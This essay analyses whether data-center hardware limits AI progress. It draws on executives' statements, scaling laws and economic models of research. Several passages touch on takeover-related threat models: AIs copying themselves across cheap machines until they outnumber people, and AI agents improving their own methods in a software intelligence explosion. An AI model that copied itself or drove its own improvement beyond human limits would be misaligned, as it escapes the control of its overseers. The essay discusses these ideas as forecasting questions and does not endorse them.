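# Is data-center hardware the bottleneck to AI progress, and could there be a hardware overhang?

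## What the bottleneck claim and the hardware-overhang argument say

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, holds that AI progress can go only as fast as the world builds computing hardware. The counterargument is that somebody could find a much better method when plenty of hardware already exists. One large cluster of computers would then be enough, and a lack of new hardware would not have been what held AI back.

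### What the hardware is and what it does

AI developers rely on chips that do very many simple calculations at once. The best known are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia designs. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. "Compute" means either the total amount of calculation or the hardware that performs it. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

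An AI data center is a group of buildings full of these chips and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary data-center rack. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it outdoors. Because power is the hardest thing to supply, builders usually state the size of a site in gigawatts. One gigawatt (a billion watts) powers somewhat fewer than 10,000 such racks, or at most about 700,000 chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs about as much electricity as Seattle. Epoch AI estimated that it would cost $32 billion, take around two years to build, and have more than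 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Developers use this hardware in three ways. Training compute is used to produce a particular model. Experimental compute is used for research: running small trials, testing new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run finished models for users.

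The final training run takes a smaller share of research and development (R&D) compute spending than most people expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The final run's share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does. These figures exclude inference, the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, then about 6% of its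 total compute spending went to final runs, 54% to experiments and 40% to inference.

### Training, efficiency and effective compute

A language model is a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one in four, the loss is 1.39, the natural logarithm of four. If that probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69.

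As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish in about 23 days. Twice as many chips would halve the time, or allow twice as much computation in the same time.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If a developer has the model try 100,000 problems 64 times each, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, the model writes 64 billion tokens and the developer gets 6.4 million grades. Most of the work is running the model, which is why Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning gets less useful arithmetic out of each chip than pretraining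 does.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. If last year's method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. A developer that also triples its hardware has twelve times the effective compute it had a year ago, with a factor of three from hardware and a factor of four from efficiency.

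Estimates of how fast efficiency rises are uncertain. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of running models. A more recent essay in Epoch AI's newsletter includes the later training stages and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

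The same essay raises two complications. One is that much "algorithmic" progress may come from better data, some of which other models produce. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model called BERT for 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so a training run that uses little compute can depend on an earlier run that used much more.

The gain from a method can also depend on the size of the run. The essay cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the best methods help most at large scale, an existing big cluster would gain a great deal from a new method, which supports the overhang argument. But a researcher with little hardware might test that method, see a small improvement, and drop it, which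 supports the bottleneck claim.

### Three claims inside "hardware is the bottleneck"

The statement that hardware limits AI progress can mean at least three things, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Hardware may limit the next model, meaning that the developer knows what it wants to train but lacks the chips to train it at the size it wants. A better model from a smaller run would count against this if the developer had enough hardware for a larger run, as would a much larger run that brought almost no improvement.

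Hardware may instead limit research by restricting how many ideas researchers can test, in which case more chips would mean more discoveries. The spending shares above fit this reading, since developers put most of their research compute into experiments, but they show only what companies choose to buy, not what they get for it. A run of important methods from groups with little hardware would count against this reading, as would a finding that tests on small models reliably predict what works on large ones. If small-model tests are good enough, a shortage of chips cannot slow discovery very much.

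Finally, hardware may limit use, because more people want to run existing models than the installed chips can serve. Idle chips and falling rental prices would refute this, but the reverse is happening in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the buildout. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU has risen about 30% this year. This is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but it is also the furthest from what people usually mean by AI progress, because a company can be short of chips for its customers even when it needs a new idea, rather than more chips, to build its next model.

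The claims affect one another. The same chips can often serve customers or run experiments, so a shortage in one use makes chips harder to get for the other. Calling hardware a "limit" can mean that only more hardware would speed up progress or, more weakly, that more hardware would help and better ideas might too. Evidence for the weaker claim is easy to find, but only the stronger one rules out the counterargument.

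### Where "hardware overhang" comes from

The phrase grew out of an argument about when human-level AI would arrive. Several prominent AI researchers had predicted that processors as powerful as the human brain would soon be cheap, and that software with human-level abilities would follow within about two decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed that prediction in a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post on their talk, Sandberg (2010) doubted that better hardware would lead to such software. He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Perhaps the field was waiting for rare insights, which come one after another and which more staff cannot speed up.

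Sandberg then set out two cases. If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they have just enough computing power to run it. They have little left over for more copies, so the transition is gradual and can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving for years after it is sufficient. The surplus computing power is a "hardware overhang". When the missing insight comes, the developer can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions, so the transition is abrupt.

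Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the related term "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom wrote that with such an overhang, AIs could copy themselves across cheap existing machines until they outnumbered people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed the overhang among the reasons AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it, since a project that had proved itself could buy much more hardware. He also allowed for the opposite case, in which the first human-level system comes from a large project on expensive supercomputers that nobody can scale up cheaply.

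A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter, thought the opposite case much more likely. The reader argued that if hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, developers should already be using a lot of it. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra hardware until some method suddenly made it possible, but recognized that this sudden jump would itself need explaining. The objection still holds up in 2026, as developers do not leave cheap hardware unused while they wait for an insight.

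AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Some people now use it to mean only that enough hardware for human-level AI exists somewhere in the world. That definition is nearly useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, and nobody knows how good methods can get. Three other senses are worth keeping.

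- An overhang for running exists if, when the first powerful model is finished, there is enough hardware to run very many copies of it. For example, a developer that trains a model on a giant cluster can turn the same cluster over to running it the next day.
- An overhang for training exists if the largest training runs are much smaller than existing hardware and money would allow. OpenAI had raised training compute roughly 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, and GPT-5 broke the pattern while the buildout went on. Epoch AI concluded that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".
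- An overhang from better methods exists if existing hardware would yield far more capability under a more efficient method. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, its large model of 2020, and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. In hindsight, the hardware of 2020 could have produced a much better model than it did, at least if the necessary data had existed.

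Sandberg's two cases do not fit these three senses neatly, because he assumed that a project with barely enough computing power to build its AI would have barely enough to run it. Training today's models takes vastly more computation than running a single copy. Training a model could therefore require all of the largest cluster, leaving no overhang for training, while its owner still had a very large overhang for running it.

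### The counterargument, premise by premise

The argument against the bottleneck claim relies mainly on an overhang from better methods. It has four premises, the last of which people tend to leave out:

1. Efficiency: a new method appears that gets far more capability out of the same compute.
2. Availability: a large cluster already stands, and its owner can turn it over to the new method.
3. Sufficiency: with that method, the one cluster is enough to train very powerful AI and to run it on a useful scale.
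4. Discovery: researchers could find the method with the hardware they already had.

Conclusion: further building was not what limited progress.

No single kind of evidence can test all four.

| Kind of evidence | Premise it can test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' testimony | Discovery | Whether researchers say they lack chips or ideas |
| Economic models | Discovery | Whether more research effort can make up for a fixed stock of hardware |
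| Experiments | Efficiency | How large the gain from a method is, and whether it holds in bigger runs |
| Training records | Efficiency, discovery | Whether models improved without a matching rise in compute |
| Comparisons between developers | Discovery | Whether groups with few chips find methods as good as those of richer rivals |
| Supply data | Availability | How much hardware stands, and who controls it |
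| Engineering estimates | Sufficiency | What one cluster could train, and how many copies it could run |
| Historical precedent | Efficiency, availability | Whether sudden jumps followed when hardware had piled up |

The availability premise needs some qualification, though it looks like the safest. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, cloud services and other companies' models, so a developer that wanted it would have to outbid those users. This remaining share may also shrink, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's stock about threefold. If the top two developers together started with a fifth of the total and grew at OpenAI's pace, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

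Whether hardware limits the discovery of better methods is harder to settle. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the modern version of the counterargument, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better methods themselves. They argue that the resulting feedback could outrun diminishing returns. But automated researchers also need to run experiments. If the methods that matter can be identified only in large runs, the search for them uses up the hardware counted as spare in the argument.

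The second premise requires a large cluster, which somebody had to build first. Even if every premise holds, the argument therefore applies only to construction after that cluster was finished. Altman could be right about hardware until the new method arrives, and his critics could be right after that.

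## What Sam Altman and other AI developers have said about the limit

Altman has said many times that data-center hardware is the bottleneck. He usually means that OpenAI lacks the chips to run its models for everyone who wants to use them. Less often, he has said that it lacks the chips to train a better model or test new ideas, and at least once he has said that the field needed a breakthrough.

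### 2023 and 2024

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He also said there were physical limits to how many data centers OpenAI could build and how quickly. Wired reported the remark about larger models, and people have quoted it ever since to argue that progress doesn't need more hardware. But a company that cannot get much more hardware has good reason to look for better methods, whether or not more hardware would have helped.

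Altman explained his April remark a few weeks later at a meeting with developers in London. Raza Habib, who ran the startup Humanloop, published notes of the meeting and soon took them down, but an internet archive kept a copy. According to Fortune (2023), Altman said that OpenAI could not get enough GPUs, which was delaying its short-term plans, slowing the release of new features and limiting how much data customers could put through its models. That supports the claim that hardware limits the use of existing models. Habib wrote that Altman also corrected the April remark. Altman said OpenAI's internal data showed that larger models were still better, but the company had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years and could not keep that up. He expected them to double or triple in size each year instead. This comes closer to the claim that hardware limits the next model.

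Altman made his clearest statement on the other side in November 2023 at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society. He said that language models could still improve a great deal, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability at most kinds of mental work) would take another breakthrough. He thought a superintelligent system would have to be able to discover new physics, and he doubted that training a model to imitate human text would produce that ability.

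People still quote this too, but it describes the methods of 2023. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm a16z (transcript hosted by StationLM), Altman recalled that OpenAI's scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as training compute grows, had seemed like "one giant secret", and that he had thought OpenAI would probably never be that lucky again. He came to see reasoning as a second stroke of luck. In his account, progress depended on these two discoveries, which made hardware worth buying, as well as on the hardware itself.

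In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were a little over $500 billion. The estimate for the project came from an unnamed source, and Altman never published a plan to match it. The project also seemed to conflict with his argument a year earlier that building AI early would leave less of a hardware overhang. The Journal's report suggests that he expected chips to run short for many years, but it does not separate the chips needed for training from those needed for research or use.

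### "Abundant Intelligence"

In September 2025, as Nvidia was planning to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, Altman published a blog post called "Abundant Intelligence". In a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might figure out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that if compute is limited, somebody will have to choose between them. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, a goal he called "extremely difficult".

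This too is mainly a claim about use. The choice between cancer research and tutoring arises only if a model can do either job and there aren't enough chips for both. It is much harder to know whether 10 gigawatts would be enough to make or run a model that can cure cancer, and Altman wrote only "maybe" without giving an argument.

The following month, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that energy was the binding constraint on building more chips (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at about the same time that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. "Hardware" in statements like these can mean anything from a memory chip to a power station, and the scarcest part keeps changing.

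### The shortage of 2026

Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI began 2025 worried about having too much compute. He was speaking on Invest Like the Best, a podcast by the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account by 龙, reports the interview and includes a translated transcript. OpenAI was buying a great deal of compute and did not know whether the revenue would come. It went into consumer apps and media partly to find a paying use for GPUs it had already contracted for. By the time of the interview, Altman found this absurd. He said demand for AI that was good enough and cheap enough was "basically unlimited", and that OpenAI had not bet enough.

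In the same interview, he partly addressed the argument from better methods. He said OpenAI always knew that algorithms would become more efficient, but that its work is basically to turn electricity into useful intelligence, and it will need more compute however well it does that. That may well be true, but it concerns total demand for compute rather than the hardware needed to train a particular model. Suppose a new method makes AI ten times cheaper to run and people then use twenty times as much. Chips will be scarcer than before, even if one existing cluster was enough to train the new model.

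Altman had made the same argument about demand in a Stanford interview that 李 reported in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则* in June 2026. If energy became ten times cheaper, people would use more of it, and he expects the same of AI. One person might keep ten or even a hundred agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) running at once. Demand would absorb new chips as fast as companies installed them, so the shortage would in some sense last as long as AI kept improving. When the interviewer asked what he would work on as a student, he said he would make models cheaper to run rather than build new ones.

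Invest Like The Best lists a chapter of the July interview called "Bottlenecks: Compute, Research, Data", and the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarizes such a passage in *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. According to that summary, Altman said OpenAI first lacked research ideas, then compute once the direction was clear, and then, for a while, good data after it had used up what was available. He said compute was still the main bottleneck, but research had again produced major breakthroughs over the previous half year.

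Altman's example was that the checks OpenAI does before a large training run now take as much compute as training a whole model took 18 months earlier. (The headline has a different comparison, that OpenAI's entire compute of 18 months ago is now enough for only one training run.) By OpenAI's own figures, its computing power grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or about fivefold over 18 months. If its largest runs grew at the same pace, the checks use about a fifth as much compute as the run they prepare for. This is the best support in Altman's statements for the claim that hardware limits research. If small tests reliably showed what works in a large run, OpenAI would have little reason to use so much compute on checks. But some of the checking may be ordinary caution before a very expensive run, and in the history Altman gives, the main limit changed every few years, from hardware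 to a shortage of data and back to hardware.

According to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), Altman said in another interview that month that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". OpenAI closed Sora, its video product, to free chips for coding, although Altman thought Sora would have been very successful. At an infrastructure conference held by the asset manager BlackRock, he said that decisions to use limited compute for one thing and not another almost always go badly, and that the best thing is to "flood the market" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

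In August, Altman told David Senra, who hosts a podcast about company founders, about a limit that more chips would not remove. He had expected the software industry to change very quickly after GPT-4, but had underestimated the inertia of people and companies. He still worked through his own email and to-do lists largely by hand, even though he had access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) interprets his remarks to mean that the bottleneck is moving from the intelligence of models to human habits, and that reading fits what he said. This inertia also qualifies his talk of unlimited demand, since people who do not change how they work will not each run a hundred agents.

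By October, memory was the scarcest part. In the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman why high prices had not brought more supply. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman answered, according to Constantin's article *Sam Altman* (2026) in The Next Web. Memory makers had once nearly gone bankrupt from building too many factories and were still cautious.

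Altman's long-term answer was what he called self-replicating data centers. AI-controlled robots would run chip factories, make turbines and solar panels, and build more data centers. Collison objected that the obstacle seemed to be permits and parts rather than labor. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts too, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". He was still talking about the use of AI, since he described demand for cheap, capable models. But if robots are to end the shortage, better AI has to come before the extra hardware, whereas in the bottleneck claim the hardware comes first.

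Altman made his most ambitious claim in an a16z interview released on December 6, 2026, when he said that AI could fit 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress into one year. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* reports that he identified computing power as the bottleneck, though "bottleneck" may be the reporter's word. It also reports that he expected planned construction to ease the pressure on data centers, a more hopeful view than he had given at Stanford six months earlier. He thought institutions would be a separate limit, because a drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

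Compute matters so much in this picture because of what Altman calls swarms, leaderless groups of up to 10,000 agents working on one problem. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the interview, he describes them as an additional dimension of the scaling laws. The agents work without regard to who gets the credit, and they drop an approach as soon as they find a better one. If more copies of a finished model make more discoveries, a shortage of inference compute also slows research, possibly including research into better AI methods. This helps Altman's case, because more chips would bring faster discovery. But it also makes the overhang for running models more important, because whoever owns a large cluster could start such a swarm on the day the model was ready.

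In the same conversation, Altman proposed that society limit how much more intelligent than people models may become. He was not very confident that humanity would stay out of trouble if developers let AI improve itself without restriction now. His proposal suggests that he did not expect the shortage of data centers to keep progress to a safe pace.

### Other developers

Other executives agree that compute is short, and most of them are also talking about the compute needed to serve users. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in February 2026 that compute capacity kept him up at night, and listed power, land and supply chains among the constraints. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described compute in June as the company's main competitive advantage, according to a summary of her interview on All-In (2026), a business podcast. OpenAI has to commit money for compute two to three years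 before the revenue arrives.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic inputs, above all compute, data and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He calls this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It supports the claim that hardware limits the next model, with data as a second limit. But when he repeated it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he also said Anthropic did not buy as much compute as it could because a company that orders for the revenue it hopes to have goes bankrupt if its revenue falls somewhat short.

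Together with Altman's remark about the financial markets, this indicates that the shortage of 2026 came partly from limits on financing, not only from the limit Altman describes on how much hardware the world can build. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked some chips in 2026 because they had decided not to order them one to three years earlier, when they could not be sure of paying for them. More willing lenders might have brought some of that hardware sooner, though they could not have done much about a true physical limit.

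Researchers give a more mixed account than executives. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI depends on transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning, all of which developers already have. If he is right, most of the remaining work is scaling and engineering, which makes hardware more important. But he also expected pretraining to bring diminishing returns in 2025, so he was not simply recommending larger pretraining runs. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that his lab put about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he expected AGI to need both.

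Ilya Sutskever comes closest to denying that hardware is the limit. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two GPUs, and that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. He thought researchers need some compute, but that it is far from obvious they need the largest amount anybody has.

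Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a developer build the best possible system, especially when all its rivals use the same methods. But he denied that hardware limits the discovery of new methods, which is the part of the claim that the overhang argument depends on. His examples are good evidence that important ideas can start small, though he picked them after the fact, and the two older ones come from a time when even the largest experiments were small. He was also speaking before the advances of 2026, and Altman's remark about the cost of checks suggests that testing an idea at the frontier has become much more expensive since then.

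### Interests and inside knowledge

Developers know which experiments are delayed by a lack of chips, which ones managers turned down, and how much more compute improved a model, but they publish very little of this. Outsiders can check the claim about use against rental prices, which have risen, but they have no similar way to check a claim that research is short of compute. A laboratory where every team wants more chips would look much the same to them whether or not the extra experiments led to discoveries.

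The people who say that compute is the limit gain if others believe it. "Abundant Intelligence" connected compute directly to OpenAI's revenue and promised new ideas for financing it, and Friar was discussing a $122 billion funding round when she called compute an advantage. In July, Altman said that intelligence itself was becoming a commodity and that the scale of a company's compute would protect it for longer. An investor who accepts this has a reason to fund whoever is building the most compute, which benefits OpenAI. The claim could still be true, and OpenAI and its partners are committing enormous sums that they would lose if the demand did not appear. But a large chip order is mostly evidence that the buyer expects customers, and much weaker evidence that the next important method will need those chips.

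Sutskever has the opposite incentive. His company had raised about $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, and would struggle to raise more if investors thought that the biggest cluster always wins. Because both men have a stake in their main message, their concessions count for more than the message itself. Sutskever conceded that compute helps to build the best system, and Altman conceded that research had again produced major breakthroughs. In July Altman also said that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was very close to AGI. Two of the gaps he named were that it could not keep learning as it worked and could not do complex physical tasks on its own, but he did not say that closing either gap depended on a larger data center.

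Inside knowledge has not made AI developers' forecasts reliable. Altman was wrong about how fast software companies would change after GPT-4, and within 18 months OpenAI went from fearing that GPUs would sit unused to regretting that it had not ordered more. Insiders also disagree about how much hardware a new idea needs. Altman and Sutskever came to different views on this, although they worked at the same company until 2024 and could see the same experiments.

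## Economic and mathematical models of when hardware is the limiting input

Mathematical models reduce the disagreement to a few quantities that researchers can try to measure, but they cannot settle how much hardware a new idea needs. Scaling laws describe what a developer gains from a larger training run with the same method. Economic models of research describe how developers find better methods and whether more researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips.

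### What a larger training run buys

In its simplest form, a scaling law for pretraining is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

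If α is 0.05, a thousand-fold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or 0.71, a cut of about 29%. A million-fold rise roughly halves it, and halving it again would take another million-fold rise. If E is 1.7, a model with a reducible loss of 0.6 has a total loss of 2.3 and typically gives the right token a probability of 10%. With a million times the compute, the total loss falls to 2.0 and the probability rises to between 13% and 14%. These results depend heavily on α; if it were 0.15, a thousand-fold rise in compute would cut the reducible loss by about 65%.

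The equation also assumes that the developer has enough text and divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that the basic model is still Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling law that accounts for both data and compute. They add that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders have no comparable equation for this stage of training, which developers now rely on.

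Effective compute takes the place of C in this equation, so a more efficient method has the same effect as more hardware. If a new method is 1,000 times as efficient, an existing cluster reaches the loss that the old method would have reached on a cluster 1,000 times as large. The scaling law shows how much effective compute a given reduction in loss requires, but not whether chip factories or researchers can supply it sooner.

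It also doesn't show how useful the better model will be. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. A model can improve greatly at the few that matter, such as the decisive step in a proof, while its average loss barely changes. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task without error from 37% to 90%. Reinforcement learning, or more computation at the time of use, can also make a model far more useful without lowering its pretraining loss.

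The effect of more compute looks larger on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, than it does in the loss. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold rise. That is nearly the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its much later Claude Opus 4.8. With α = 0.05, the same tenfold rise cuts the reducible loss by only 11%. The slope comes from comparing models that often differ in method as well as compute, so some of the gains attributed to compute may come from better methods. Even so, looking only at the loss would badly understate what more compute has brought.

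### When researchers can replace chips

Economists describe research in much the same way as factory output, with a production function that turns inputs into a quantity of useful work. Let H be research labor, whether people or AI agents do it, K experimental compute, and R research output. A common choice is

R = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of compute limits output no matter how much labor is added. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^γ·H^(1−γ).

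Suppose labor and compute both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI agents then increase research labor 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the bracket are −1, so R = 1/(½ × 1/1,000 + ½), or about 2. Output only doubles because most of the new researchers have no chips to test their ideas on.

| σ | Research output after labor rises 1,000-fold | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
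|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

The weights matter too. If compute has a weight of two-thirds rather than a half, output at σ = 1 rises only tenfold.

More research does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In a standard growth model, algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate dS/dt = θ·S^φ·R^λ, where R is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. The returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), measure how many times efficiency doubles when research doubles. If efficiency and research have both been growing threefold a year, r is 1.

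If AI agents do the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many agents. If labor were the only input and r were above 1, doubling the number of agents would more than double efficiency, which would in turn more than double the number of agents, and progress would keep accelerating without new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It would satisfy the discovery premise of the overhang argument, because the agents would find the better methods on existing hardware.

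When compute is also an input, how much of this still holds depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 if compute's weight γ is one-half and 3 if it is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

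These conditions concern whether acceleration could continue indefinitely. Even with σ below 1, progress could speed up for a while. At σ = 0.83, research could go at most 32 times as fast, which might bring a great deal of progress before new ideas became harder to find and research slowed again.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI developers bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more a company increased its compute per employee in response, the more easily it can presumably substitute one for the other.

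Their baseline estimate is σ = 2.58. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. With that value, research output in the worked example above would rise about 330-fold.

Their alternative assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. One input is therefore the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training run. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

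The two results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, they shifted spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can substitute for labor. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, they shifted spending toward an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not easily replace it with labor.

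The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, so even the OpenAI figure is in doubt. The assumption is most a problem for the estimate based on large experiments, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

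The baseline estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. When they use only data from 2020 on, σ is 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Their paper is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need computation of any kind or a few very large runs.

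### The case for compute as a brake

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that software probably cannot advance far ahead of hardware. Epoch AI had earlier found an explosion in software progress about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is most likely wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. They point out that, of all software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. They also note that scientists have automated large parts of their work before, with programming libraries and laboratory equipment, and saw only modest gains in overall progress.

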